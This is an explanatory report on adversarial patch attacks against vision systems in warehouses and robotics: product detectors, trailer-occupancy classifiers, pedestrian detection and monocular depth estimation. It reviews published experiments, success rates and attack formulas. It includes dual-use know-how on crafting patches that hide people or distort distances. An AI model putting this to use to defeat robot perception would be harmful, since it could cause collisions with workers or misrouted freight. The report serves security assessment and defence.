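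Invented products often had boxes of the wrong size. The researchers compared each false box with the area a plausible product would have filled. In the digital tests, the agreement was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the patch overlapped a real product, the false box was about as large as a product. When the patch lay on the background, the box was limited to roughly the size of the patch. An order-picking system that knew the dimensions of its stock could therefore reject boxes too small for the product they are supposed to contain, but an attacker could respond by putting the patch on a product or printing it larger.

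### Why altering is hardest

The toy example of the shampoo bottle shows why an altering attack is difficult. The object score is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.5, so the box passes only if a class score is at least 0.56. To relabel the bottle as a glass jar, the patch has to lower the "shampoo" score from 0.95 to below 0.56 and raise the "glass jar" score from 0.02 to at least 0.56.

Suppose that the patch gets only part of the way, with "shampoo" at 0.30 and "glass jar" at 0.40:

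0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 and 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36

Neither product reaches 0.5, so the software discards the box. The attacker wanted a wrong label and has hidden the bottle instead.

Na and colleagues found it so difficult to raise the target product's score that they gave this part of the task extra weight in the loss. Altering still succeeded in only about a tenth of the frames in the shelf tests. In most of the altering tests, though, the detector reported an object in far fewer frames than usual. In some frames it reported a product that was neither the real one nor the target.

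The digital tests on fruit with Faster R-CNN are the clearest case. The altering patches produced the chosen label about 2% of the time, no more often than random noise did. But they reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.994 to about 0.105, about as much as patches designed to hide fruit, which reduced it to between 0.106 and 0.135. Random noise reduced it to 0.267.

For an order-picking arm, 10% would therefore understate how often an altering patch interferes with the work, though it would still be the relevant figure for wrong deliveries. The difference matters because a missing item leaves an order incomplete, so someone can look for it before the order leaves, while a wrong item may reach the customer if no later check catches it.

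### Matching the colours of the product

Na and colleagues also tested whether knowing a product's colours makes an attack easier. They had noticed that patches in earlier work tended to take on the colours or shapes of the class they imitated, such as zebras and aeroplanes. They computed altering patches for all 21 snack classes from three starting points: plain grey, random colours, and colours based on the target product's average. All three led to similar-looking patches, with success rates between 24% and 26%. Starting from the product's colours was faster, reaching that level in about 86 rounds of computation, compared with 140 from grey.

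The researchers then added a term to the loss for creating and altering attacks that rewards a patch for having the same mix of colours as the product:

$$L_{\text{colour}} = \sum_i \frac{\big(H_{\text{product}}(i) - H_{\text{patch}}(i)\big)^2}{H_{\text{product}}(i) + H_{\text{patch}}(i)}$$

Here *H(i)* is the amount of colour *i* in the image. As an invented example with three colours, suppose that a packet is 60% red, 30% yellow and 10% white. A patch that is 20% red, 30% yellow and 50% white gives

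0.4²/0.8 + 0 + 0.4²/0.6 = 0.47

For a patch that is 50% red, 30% yellow and 20% white, the term is about 0.04. It compares only the amounts of each colour, so the attacker can still arrange the colours in any pattern that misleads the detector.

The term had a small effect. In digital tests, it raised the success rate of altering attacks on snacks from 16.5% to at most 18.0%, and of creating attacks on fruit from 44% to at most 48%. The evidence for choosing the term was also weak. Na and colleagues compared ten measures of colour similarity with the success of their patches. The one they adopted had a correlation of 0.284 with success, which is more likely to be a chance result because it was the best of ten. The other nine correlations were negative.

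### Some products are much easier to imitate

The average success rates for creating and altering attacks combine target classes that worked well with others that hardly worked. Suppose a creating attack succeeded in 60% of frames for two target products and never for three others. Its average would be 24%, but an attacker who knew which two products worked could choose one of them and succeed in 60% of frames.

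In Na and colleagues' digital tests, creating attacks succeeded up to 79% of the time for the easiest snack class and 100% for the easiest fruit class. The best results for altering attacks were 53% for a snack and 59% for a fruit. On the shelf, creating attacks never succeeded for some target classes, but those targeting three snack classes and three fruit classes worked with most of the products that carried the patch. The same three fruit classes were also vulnerable to altering attacks.

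YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN process images differently but had similar patterns of easy and difficult classes, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the products or the training images. Na and colleagues suspect that the detectors rely on features that predict the class in the training images but mean nothing to a person and change easily under rotation or noise. They left testing this explanation to future work.

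The researchers recommend running simulated attacks for every product in the catalogue, which would let an operator give the vulnerable ones extra protection. They also advise keeping the list of vulnerable classes secret, but secrecy would help less if an attacker could find the same classes by testing another detector trained on the same products. The similar patterns in YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN suggest that this might work.

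### Attackers without the shop's model

In all the shelf tests, the attacker had the victim detector's weights. Na and colleagues studied weaker attackers only on digital images. They attacked YOLOv5 with patches computed against Faster R-CNN and against a substitute trained on YOLOv5's outputs. The percentages below are for patches that started from random colours.

| Attack on YOLOv5, digital images | Random noise | Patch from Faster R-CNN | Patch from a substitute | Patch from the victim itself |
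|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, snacks | 33.6% | 50.3% | 71.7% | 90.6% |
| Hiding, fruit | 39.4% | 54.9% | 61.8% | 90.6% |
| Creating, snacks | 0.3% | 1.3% | 11.2% | 33.3% |
| Creating, fruit | 0.6% | 0.8% | 21.0% | 47.9% |
| Altering, snacks | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| Altering, fruit | 0.8% | 1.3% | 10.4% | 21.2% |

Creating and altering attacks rarely worked when the patch had been developed against a different type of detector. Even for the three most vulnerable target classes, neither attack succeeded more than 4.4% of the time. Hiding attacks transferred better, even after accounting for the effect of random noise. To hide an object, a patch only has to disrupt whatever the detector relies on, and two detectors are probably similar enough for some of that disruption to affect both. Producing a particular false label depends more on the details of one model.

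The substitute recovered much of the lost effect, but it was a larger version of the YOLOv5 model it imitated. An attacker who guessed the wrong family of detector would probably do worse. The attacker also needs to see many of the target detector's outputs. A shop may show these on a screen or a receipt, but the sender of a parcel normally can't see the output of a warehouse detector.

Patches designed to transfer might do better than these. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Checkout Using Perceptual and Attentional Bias*, had already tried to make one patch that would work on many products and on models the attacker had never seen. Their target was automatic checkout, in which software identifies a customer's products from an image.

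Image models depend heavily on texture, so the researchers started the patch from textures in images whose classification was very uncertain, because a small change to such images is enough to alter the output. Different models also tend to focus on similar parts of the same image, so the researchers computed the patch to disrupt that shared pattern of attention.

Wang and colleagues report that their patch attack outperformed earlier ones on a large set of checkout images and in physical-world tests on the online shopping platforms Taobao and JD. Na and colleagues describe that work as focused on hiding products, so it doesn't show that false labels can also be made to transfer.

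### From a shelf to a picking arm

In an order-picking system that recognises individual products, the same recognition step decides what the arm picks. Altering should still be harder than hiding, because the difficulty comes from how detectors combine scores rather than from the shelf. Differences between products are also likely to persist, so an operator can't test a few items and assume the rest behave the same way. For an arm like Robin, which treats packages alike whatever they contain, the results on hiding matter more than those on false product names.

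These percentages do not carry over to a robot arm picking from warehouse bins. Products in a bin lie on top of one another at all angles, and a warehouse may stock thousands of them instead of 21. The camera may look straight down or move with the arm. An attack's success rate per frame also differs from the robot's failure rate per pick, because the arm may act on a single image or look at an item several times.

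No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover printed patches on parcels, on bins of mixed products or against an order-picking robot. The closest work in logistics, *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025), concerns a model that estimates how full a trailer is, and it involved no picking. The real robot in *One Patch, Many Policies* performed manipulation tasks but did not fill orders.

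*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) used printed words instead of computed patterns, and followed a recognition error through to the robot's grasp. In the simulation, a household robot had to fetch a named object, such as a cup, and carry it to another place. One network outlined the objects in view. A second, CLIP, scored how well each outlined object matched the name, and the robot stored the result in a three-dimensional map of the room. The researchers placed a sticker with the object's name on a surface that the robot would reach before it reached the real object.

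The robot picked the wrong object in 40 of 59 runs. In 37 of them it took the sticker itself, and in the other three it took a knife standing in front of the sticker, because the printed word was visible in the background of the knife's image. In several runs the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then came back for it, relying on the label stored in its map. Seeing other parts of the room didn't correct the error because the software never rechecked the label.

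Raising the threshold enough to exclude the stickers would also have excluded the objects the robot was supposed to fetch, because a sticker with the right word scored as high as the real object. Real target objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25.

Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP stage themselves because the original robot software was not vulnerable to printed words. They also had only 59 usable runs. Without stickers, the robot completed 10 of 1,199 tasks and failed only at the final placement in another 49. The simulator did not model contact and let the robot pick up anything within reach, so a real gripper might go to the sticker and fail to lift it.

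## An empty cargo trailer that was classified as full

Carriers use cameras to judge how full a trailer is. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025), Nder and Hedna put patches inside simulated trailers to make a classifier report an empty trailer as full, or a full one as empty. They did not test printed patches or real trailers.

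### What the estimate controls

The estimate matters most to less-than-truckload (LTL) carriers, which combine several customers' freight in one trailer. Their planners have to know how much space is left before adding freight or choosing a route. SkyBitz recommends cameras for this purpose in *LTL carriers can use full trailer visibility to grow margins*, though as a vendor it has an interest in doing so. *EfficientCargo*, from the research institute Fraunhofer IML, describes a system that checks in real time whether more cargo fits and connects to transport and warehouse management software.

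If such software classifies an empty trailer as full, which Nder and Hedna call denial of service, the planner skips the trailer and its space goes unsold. If the software classifies a full trailer as empty, which they call concealment, the planner may assign freight that doesn't fit.

Nder and Hedna also list billing among the uses of these estimates, but the effect on a bill depends on how the carrier charges. Old Dominion Freight Line, in *The Power of Data Accuracy in LTL Shipping*, describes prices based on density, a shipment's weight divided by its volume. An industry official quoted there expects 70 to 80% of freight to be priced on density alone. A wrong label for the whole trailer wouldn't change such a price, because the carrier measures each shipment separately. But it could change the bill of a customer who pays for the share of a trailer their goods fill.

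### The simulated trailers and the classifier

Nder and Hedna created 5,910 scenes with Mitsuba 3, a program that calculates how light travels through a three-dimensional model. Each scene shows a trailer that is empty, medium or full. They trained ConvNeXtV2-Atto, the smallest model in a family of convolutional networks, to tell the three apart.

Like the classifier in Brown and colleagues' toaster experiment, the model returns one label for the whole image, so the attacker only has to make the wrong label more probable than the other two. Nder and Hedna had the model's weights and placed the patches on interior surfaces visible to the camera.

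On images without patches, the classifier scored above 0.99 for each class, where 1 means no errors. But it had been trained on the same kind of synthetic scenes, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would classify photographs of real trailers, with their dirt, damage and unfamiliar cargo.

### Pasting a patch flat or rendering it in the scene

When an attacker pastes a patch onto a finished image, the patch covers the pixels that recorded the light on the wall, the shadow of a pallet and any box in front of the wall. It therefore looks evenly lit and appears in front of everything.

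Rendering puts the patch into the scene before there is an image. The software attaches it to a wall of the model trailer, adds lamps, cargo and a camera, and follows the light from the lamps to the surfaces and on to the camera. For a matte surface, a simplified version of the result is

$$c = v \cdot e \cdot p$$

where *p* is the colour of one point on the patch, *e* is the amount of light reaching that point, and *c* is the colour the camera records. The factor *v* is 1 if the camera can see the point and 0 if cargo blocks the view.

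For example, suppose two neighbouring dots on a patch have brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2. Pasted flat, they differ by 0.6. On a wall in a dark corner, where *e* is 0.25, the camera records 0.20 and 0.05, a difference of 0.15. If a box stands in front of them, the camera records neither. A pattern that depends on strong contrast between the two dots could therefore fail in the scene even if it worked when pasted.

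Mitsuba can also run the calculation backwards, from the classifier's error to the colours of the patch. In the simplified formula, the slope for each point on the patch is the slope at the camera's pixel multiplied by *v* and *e*. A brightly lit point has a strong influence on the result, a dark one has little, and a hidden one has none. Averaging over many scenes tends to produce patterns that work under the lighting and from the viewpoints that occur in practice. Flat pasting can imitate some changes in lighting and viewpoint by brightening or tilting the patch at random, but it doesn't connect them to the positions of the lamps and cargo.

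Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, computed a pattern for the surface of a sphere and found that only the part facing the camera changed much. They also point out that renderers like Mitsuba can't simulate complex weather or moving objects, and that setting up scenes takes specialist work. These limits matter less inside a parked trailer than on a street.

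### How much rendering added

The table gives the share of attacks in which the classifier returned the label that Nder and Hedna wanted.

| Attack | Flat pasting | Rendering in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Empty to full | 26.51% | 84.94% |
| Full to empty | 10.11% | 30.32% |

Rendering roughly tripled the success rate in both directions. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of scenes under the paper's test counts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

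Nder and Hedna computed the colours of the flat patches too, so these patches are not controls. Any large coloured square on a bare wall might look somewhat like cargo to the classifier, which could account for part of the 84.94%.

Rendering also helped in tests with real cameras, though by less. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) computed patches meant to make a YOLO detector report a person, a car, a traffic light or a stop sign. They displayed the patches on a monitor in front of three cameras. At least one camera's detector reported the intended object in 71% of cases for patches computed with rendering, and in 51% for patches computed with flat transformations.

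Part of this gain came from computing each patch for three viewpoints at once. Răduţoiu and colleagues scored each patch by the number of cameras it fooled and the detector's confidence. The average score was 2.08 for flat patches, 2.51 with rendering alone, and 2.99 with rendering and three viewpoints. Rendering accounted for about half of the improvement on this measure.

The advantage was clearest on surfaces turned away from the camera. When the monitor showed the patches on a rotated billboard, 3% of the flat "person" patches fooled all three cameras, compared with 48% when the patches faced forwards. This matters for trailers because a camera at the door sees the side walls at a steep angle.

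When the researchers then showed the patches on a T-shirt, a shape they had not used in the calculation, the flat method did better for two of the four target objects. Rendering seems to help most when the attacker has a good model of the surface that will carry the patch. Nder and Hedna had such a model because they attacked the kind of trailer they had built themselves. A monitor also produces its own light, so Răduţoiu and colleagues' test can't show how much the simulated shadows and lamps contributed.

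Flat pasting can also exaggerate the danger of a patch. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, reconstructed seven real scenes in 3D from photographs and inserted patches into them. Attack success rates in the reconstructions showed 99.30% agreement with rates from photographs of the physical patches, while rates in flat-pasted images showed 93.54%. Flat pasting was usually close, but in near views from the side it could predict high success for a patch that almost never worked in reality.

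This is consistent with the low rates for flat pasting in the cargo experiment. Yuan and Zhang measured the same finished patch in different ways, while Nder and Hedna compared different ways of computing a patch. An attacker who relies on flat pasting may produce a weaker patch and overestimate how well it works.

### Why a full trailer was harder to disguise

Attacks towards "full" succeeded 2.6 times as often as attacks towards "empty" with flat pasting and 2.8 times as often with rendering, so rendering did not create the difference. Nder and Hedna explain that cargo in the image is strong evidence that the trailer is full, and one patch cannot cancel it.

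The classifier gives each class a raw score and then converts the scores to probabilities. To illustrate the explanation with invented numbers, suppose a patch can shift the gap between the "full" and "empty" scores by 5 points in favor of the wrong class. If "empty" leads by 4 in an empty trailer, the patch puts "full" ahead by 1. If "full" leads by 8 in a full trailer, it still leads by 3 after the attack.

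Those leads correspond to probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97% without a patch, leaving "medium" aside. Both answers are correct, so an accuracy score would not show that one is much easier to overturn. Measuring the leads on clean images would test the explanation directly.

Research on how networks represent missing things makes the explanation plausible. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. Red and blue pixels raised the score for "no green pixel", and green pixels lowered it. If the cargo classifier treats "empty" similarly, bare walls raise its score for "empty" and visible boxes lower it. A patch that resembles a bare wall could then raise the score, but any boxes still visible around it would lower it.

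However, one patch can cancel much of the evidence in the rest of an image. Hesse and colleagues also inserted small squares into a corner of images that strongly activated particular neurons in larger networks. The rest of the image still contained whatever had activated the neuron, but in one network, squares chosen to suppress the neuron reduced its average activation from 2.98 to 0.94. Random squares reduced it only to 2.68.

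*LaVAN* (2018) reports a similar effect on a classifier's final output, where a small computed patch reduced the probability of the correct class to nearly zero at positions across the image. Nder and Hedna's patches also succeeded on full trailers in 30.32% of cases, so the cargo made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

The label "empty" may be difficult to produce, whatever the trailer contains. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), an attack that did not use patches made one network output "bicycle" in 95.3% of cases but "road" in only 14.6%. The researchers suggest that some classes depend on colours or coarse features that an attack can't easily imitate. An empty trailer resembles a road in that both are mostly large plain surfaces.

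The available space may also matter, because cargo in a full trailer covers much of the walls and floor, which can leave less visible surface for a patch.

Testing patches on half-full trailers could help separate these explanations. If patches rarely turned "medium" into "empty" even when little cargo was in view, the label would probably be the main obstacle. If the success rate fell steadily as cargo was added and the visible patch stayed the same size, Nder and Hedna's explanation would be more convincing.

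### From simulated to real trailers

No published follow-up appears to have tested adversarial patches on cameras that inspect real trailers, pallets or containers. Nder and Hedna's study is a preprint, and its rates apply to an attacker who has the classifier's weights and can simulate the trailer accurately. An attacker without the weights would have to rely on transfer from another model, which rarely produced a chosen false label in Na and colleagues' digital tests. The patch might also lose some of its effect when printed.

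Carriers are starting to use image models on real loads, though mostly to check safety. Trucking Dive reported in January 2026 that the LTL carrier XPO was piloting a model at all its service centres. Dock workers already photographed every loaded trailer before closing the door, and the model now flags any trailer that can't be closed and gives the reason. A worker at the open door can check the model's output against the cargo and see any patch, but a planner who receives only the word "full" from a remote camera can't.

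Real photographs also have problems that a simulation can leave out. *AI-Supported Assessment of Load Safety* (2023) describes a system that sorts drivers' and loaders' photographs into safe loads, unsafe loads and unusable images, because some photographs don't show the whole cargo or the structure of the truck. Nder and Hedna's classifier has no class for unusable images, so it labels every image empty, medium or full, even when a patch covers part of the view.

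## Obstacles that a mobile robot fails to see

A robot driving down a warehouse aisle may have only a second or two to detect a person. If it relies on cameras, a patch can make it miss an obstacle in three ways. A person can carry a patch that hides them from the detector. A patch on a wall or sign can stop the detector from finding anything else in the image. A patch can also cause a network that estimates distance from a single camera to overestimate the distance to a surface.

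### How late is too late

A robot that moves at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and brakes at a rate *a* needs this distance to stop:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 0.75 m before the brakes engage and 1.125 m while braking, so it needs 1.875 m to stop. If it first detects a person 1.5 m away, only 0.75 m remains when the brakes engage, and it hits the person at √(1.5² − 2 × 1 × 0.75), or about 0.87 m/s.

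| Distance at which the robot first detects the person | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | Stops 12.5 cm short |
| 1.5 m | Hits the person at 0.87 m/s |
| 1.0 m | Hits the person at 1.32 m/s |
| 0.75 m or less | Hits the person at the full 1.5 m/s |

The distance at which a patch stops working matters much more than its average success rate over the whole approach. If a robot approaches a person from 10 m away, a patch on the person that works until the robot is 2 m away causes no collision. If the patch works until 1 m, the robot hits the person at 1.32 m/s. The two patches work for 80% and 90% of the approach, so their average success rates are similar.

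A patch that works only at close range can also be dangerous. If it hides the person for only the last 2 m, the robot has already detected them, but it may speed up again if its software discards objects as soon as the detector stops reporting them. Software that waits for several detections in a row before braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, adds to the delay. This robot travels another 0.75 m if it waits an extra half second.

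### A patch on the person

Research on hiding people from detectors goes back to a 2019 experiment by Thys and colleagues, which is now mainly of historical interest. Their detector, YOLOv2, already had a successor when they published. They imagined an intruder walking past a surveillance camera while holding up a cardboard square about 40 cm wide.

In tests on photographs of pedestrians, the patch was pasted at a fixed place within each box the detector returned. The best patch hid about three quarters of the people from the detector. When it failed, it was usually off-centre.

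The printed patch worked in the video frames the researchers show, and they found that it mattered how the patch was held. But they didn't count how often it worked or measure any distances, so we can't tell from the test whether a robot would have seen the person in time.

This kind of patch might be less effective against a low robot. Suppose the camera is 30 cm above the floor and sees up to 20 degrees above the horizontal, and the lower edge of the patch is 1.1 m above the floor. Once the robot is closer than about 2.2 m, the whole patch is above the camera's view. The camera then sees only the lower body, while the robot in the stopping example still has room to brake. Whether it brakes depends on how well the detector recognises a pair of legs. A higher camera would keep the patch in view for longer.

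A person who turns sideways also takes the patch out of view. Later work such as *DePatch* (2024) has continued to look for patches that hide people reliably in the real world.

### A patch elsewhere in the view

An attacker who can't put anything on the obstacle could use a patch like the one in Lee and Kolter's 2019 paper *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. They suggested that a sign on the pavement might hide pedestrians and other cars from a self-driving car.

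Their method trained the patch to raise the same error that the detector's designers had used to train the detector. This error is high when the detector misses labelled objects, so the training favours patches that make it miss all of them. An earlier design, DPatch, instead trained the patch to make the detector draw a box around the patch itself. The detector could do this and still report everything else, and it often did.

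The test ran YOLOv3 on a large public set of photographs, with the patch placed at random positions. At the confidence threshold normally used for live video, the patch reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.409 to 0.072. At a threshold close to zero, the patch reduced it from 0.554 to 0.138. The paper's conclusion describes a drop from 0.554 to below 0.1, which mixes results from the two thresholds.

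Lee and Kolter give no figure for a control patch, but they say that DPatch, once limited to colours that an image can contain, was only slightly more effective than a random image. This limited DPatch reduced the score from 0.409 to 0.268 at the live-video threshold. Up to about 14 of the 34 points lost to the new patch may therefore come from having any patch in the picture, since a patch can cover objects or otherwise interfere with detection.

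The patch also has to look fairly large. In the calculation, it filled between about a fifth and three tenths of the image's width. For a camera that sees 65 degrees across, a patch 5 m away would have to be about 1.2 m wide, the size of a large poster, to fill a fifth of the image.

Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. The patch kept the detector from reporting nearby objects, including moving ones, but had less effect on objects farther from it. A patch at the side of the picture had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed to hide those the detector had reported with high confidence.

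In the webcam test, the patch hid moving objects only while the patch stayed steady. In a moving robot's camera image, a patch on a wall grows and shifts. An obstacle also grows as the robot approaches it, which usually makes the detector more confident. Both changes could make the patch fail while the robot still has room to stop, but the test didn't include them.

### A patch that changes the distance

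Some robots avoid obstacles without recognising them, by estimating the distance to every pixel and staying away from anything close. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes estimating distance with a single camera as a cheap, light alternative to laser sensors and paired cameras, and says robots already use it for navigation.

A single image doesn't contain enough information to determine distance. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a carton 0.9 m tall at 1.5 m looks as tall in the image as a person 1.8 m tall at 3 m. A depth-estimation network has to tell them apart using what it learned in training. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) argued in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* that networks rely on cues such as colour, shadows and vertical position in the image,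 which have no fixed relation to distance, and that a patch can exploit this.

They chose a false distance and computed a patch to make the network report it:

$$L_{\text{depth}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in R} \big|\,d_{\text{false}} - D_{ij}\,\big|$$

Here *R* is the area of the patch in the image and *D* is the estimated distance at each pixel. The loss falls as the estimates across the patch approach the false distance. The researchers added terms for printability and smoothness, as Thys and colleagues had done. They designed some patches to look 3 m away and others 150 m away.

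The printed patches worked on one network and much less well on another. On the second network, the patch meant to look 150 m away worked better near the top of the picture and had almost no effect near the bottom, because that network tends to estimate short distances there. The weak effect near the bottom would help a robot that uses a similar network, since nearby obstacles on the floor appear low in the picture. Yamanaka and colleagues show example images but give no success rate, and they did not test the patches on a moving robot.

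An analysis of which parts of the image influenced the network's distance estimates showed that the estimate for an area normally depended on a wide region around it. When a patch was present, the estimate depended mostly on the patch itself, and the false distances stayed close to the patch.

A false distance confined to the patch may not be enough to cause a collision. Suppose a person stands 2 m away and a patch covering a quarter of the body appears to be 10 m away. The average distance over the body is then 4 m, so a robot that uses the average would brake too late, but one that uses the nearest part would still measure 2 m.

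Later researchers tried to change where the whole object appeared to be. In 2023, Guesmi and colleagues listed several successors to Yamanaka's patch, including one designed around a particular object and one meant to be inconspicuous. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) reports an average depth error of 18 m, with more than 98% of the target car's area affected. The attacker could choose how near or far the car appeared, but could hardly shift its apparent position sideways. Very bright light and poor visibility weakened the effect because the camera could no longer record the pattern in detail.

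*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) covered vehicles with a computed texture, which caused depth errors of more than 10 m when printed on physical model vehicles. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) used a projector instead of a print and made parts of objects disappear from the estimated scene.

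### A patch on the ground in front of the obstacle

A patch can also change the estimated distance of an object it doesn't touch. In *Beware of Road Markings* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues traced which pixels most influenced the estimated distances of cars, pedestrians and roadblocks. In all eight networks they examined, the road near the object had a strong influence. They think this is because a road appears to narrow predictably with distance, so the network can use its width to estimate how far away the object is.

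The researchers put the patch on the road, disguised as an ordinary marking, where it could affect whatever appeared beyond it. The attacker had the network's weights. Across the eight networks, they report a mean relative shift of 1.507. If this measures the change as a share of the original distance, as the name suggests, the average obstacle appeared about 2.5 times as far away as before.

With an error of that size, the robot in the stopping example would hit the obstacle before its brakes engaged. It should start reacting when the obstacle is 1.875 m away, but it would not do so until the obstacle was 0.75 m away, and it would travel that distance before starting to brake. An error of 20% would delay its reaction until 1.56 m and lead to a collision at 0.79 m/s, but a robot that always added half a metre to its stopping distance would still stop in time with this smaller error.

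The result may not apply to warehouse floors, even though they also have painted lines. Liu and colleagues studied networks trained on driving images, many of which show a lane running towards the horizon. A network trained indoors might rely more on shelves or walls.

### Depth tests with moving vehicles

*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) describes a test with a patch on the rear of a moving car. The patch produced a hole in the car's estimated depth, but the hole was absent when a network trained to resist such attacks made the estimate.

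In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) fixed a printed patch to the back of a parked car, drove another car towards it, and reported the attack's success rates at different distances. The patch is meant to be harmless until someone shines coloured light on it, and different colours make the parked car look farther away or nearer.

| Network | Car looked too far away, closest range | Car looked too far away, 9–15 m | Car looked too near, closest range | Car looked too near, 9–15 m |
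|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mono2 | 45.8% | 35.4% | 66.7% | 52.5% |
| Mande | 41.7% | 33.3% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| MiDaS | 43.7% | 27.1% | 69.3% | 31.3% |

With all three networks, the patch worked more often as the car got closer, which makes it more dangerous. In another of the researchers' tests, a patch hid a stop sign from YOLOv5 in 95.1% of cases at 2 to 4 m but only 50.5% at 8 to 10 m. A nearby camera records more of the pattern, so a patch can keep working as a vehicle approaches.

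The depth figures are rough because they come from about 50 frames per distance range and one drive per lighting condition. The recorded frames also begin at 3 m. The robot in the stopping example can still avoid an obstacle that it first notices 2 m away, so these tests leave out the distances that matter most to it. The tests are more relevant to faster vehicles, since a vehicle moving at 5 m/s with the same delay and braking would need 15 m to stop.

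Jiang and colleagues also drove a small unmanned ground vehicle at 5 m/s towards a patched stop sign. Under the triggering light, detectors missed the sign in roughly 75 to 88% of cases, depending on the model and distance. In both the sign and depth tests, the researchers scored the models on recorded images, so the results don't show how a vehicle steered by those models would behave.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *π-Jack*, showed how depth errors affected a vehicle's behaviour, but in a driving simulation. Their attack manipulated the network's processing of perspective and led to sudden braking, failed lane changes and collisions.

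A second camera provides geometric information that a single image lacks, because a nearby object shifts more between the two views than a distant one. But the system still has to match points between the views, often with a neural network. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a printable patch for attacking such networks without access to their weights.

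### Indoor robots that look for an object

The closest experiment on indoor navigation hid the robot's destination rather than an obstacle. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) used a simulated robot that had to find an object, such as a television or a chair, in an unfamiliar home. They put a partly transparent patch on the object. They computed the patch from 20 camera positions around the object, using the same renderer as the cargo study.

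In a separate test, the detector missed the television in 98.35% of views with the finished patch, compared with 29.75% with a random pattern and 19.01% without a patch, so the computed pattern caused most of the effect. The paper describes 100 test views that were not used to compute the patch, but the percentages fit 121 views, which suggests that they also include the 20 views that were used.

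The effect on navigation was much smaller. Averaged over six kinds of object, the share of successful searches fell from 94.85% to 72.46%. It fell from 100% to 60% for the television and didn't fall at all for the bed. The rates for single objects are uncertain, because percentages such as 93.75% and 94.11% fit 16 and 17 runs better than the 100 the paper mentions. Chen and colleagues didn't run any searches with a random patch.

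A robot could still find the television in most searches, although the detector had missed it in nearly every test view. This may be partly because a searching robot keeps moving and can succeed after only a few good views. The navigation simulator may also explain part of the difference, because it can't display transparent materials and so showed the patch differently.

A searching robot has many chances to detect its target. In one failed run, the robot took 499 steps without detecting the television. A robot heading for an obstacle at 1.5 m/s covers the last 3 m in two seconds, so it has far fewer chances to recover from a miss. The drop of 22 percentage points is therefore a poor guide to the risk of collision.

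Chen and colleagues state that they did no physical experiments. More recent work examines other kinds of navigation. *AdvNav* (2026), for example, studies robots that follow written directions and attackers who lack the model's weights. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey, still describes research on attacks against robot navigation as relatively limited.

The table shows which of the main experiments involved a moving vehicle.

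| Experiment | Patch | Moving robot or vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | Printed, held by a person | None |
| Lee and Kolter | Printed, in front of a webcam | None |
| Yamanaka and colleagues | Printed, placed in real scenes | None |
| *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* | On the rear of a car | The car with the patch |
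| Jiang and colleagues | Printed, on a stop sign and a parked car | A ground vehicle and a driven car |
| Chen and colleagues | Rendered | A simulated robot |

No published experiment appears to have made a real warehouse vehicle hit something because of a printed patch.

### Vehicles that stop on a laser scanner

Many warehouse vehicles rely on a safety-rated laser scanner, rather than a camera, to avoid hitting people. The scanner sweeps a beam across a plane, usually horizontal and close to the floor, and times the light's return to measure distance. The vehicle stops if the scanner detects anything within a set area ahead. ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, treats the detection of people as a safety function, separate from the software that plans routes.

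Laser scanners are a strong reason against applying the camera results to warehouses. A scanner doesn't classify what it detects, so it has no image model for a patch to disrupt. Ink can change how much laser light a surface reflects, but not how long the light takes to return. In the stopping example, a scanner that covers the 1.875 m ahead would stop the robot before it reached a person standing in its path, whatever was printed on their clothes.

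*Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla et al., 2020) surveys physical attacks on vehicle sensors. The attacks on laser sensors used electronic devices or specially shaped objects, and all the patch attacks targeted cameras. One shaped object escaped detection 71% of the time by fooling a neural network that interpreted the laser measurements. A scanner that stops for anything in its area has no such network. Devices that shine light into the sensor are a more direct threat because they can blind it or create false points, but an attacker needs much more than a printed sheet to use them.

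The scanner detects only obstacles that cross its scanning plane. Suppose it sweeps 20 cm above the floor and a load sticks out 60 cm from a rack at a height of 1 m. The scanner measures the distance to the rack's leg, which is behind the front of the load. If a robot more than 1 m tall starts reacting when the leg is 1.875 m away, the load is only 1.275 m away, and the robot hits it at about 1.1 m/s. A raised fork, a tabletop or a person leaning into the aisle can cause the same problem, as can a low object beneath the beam.

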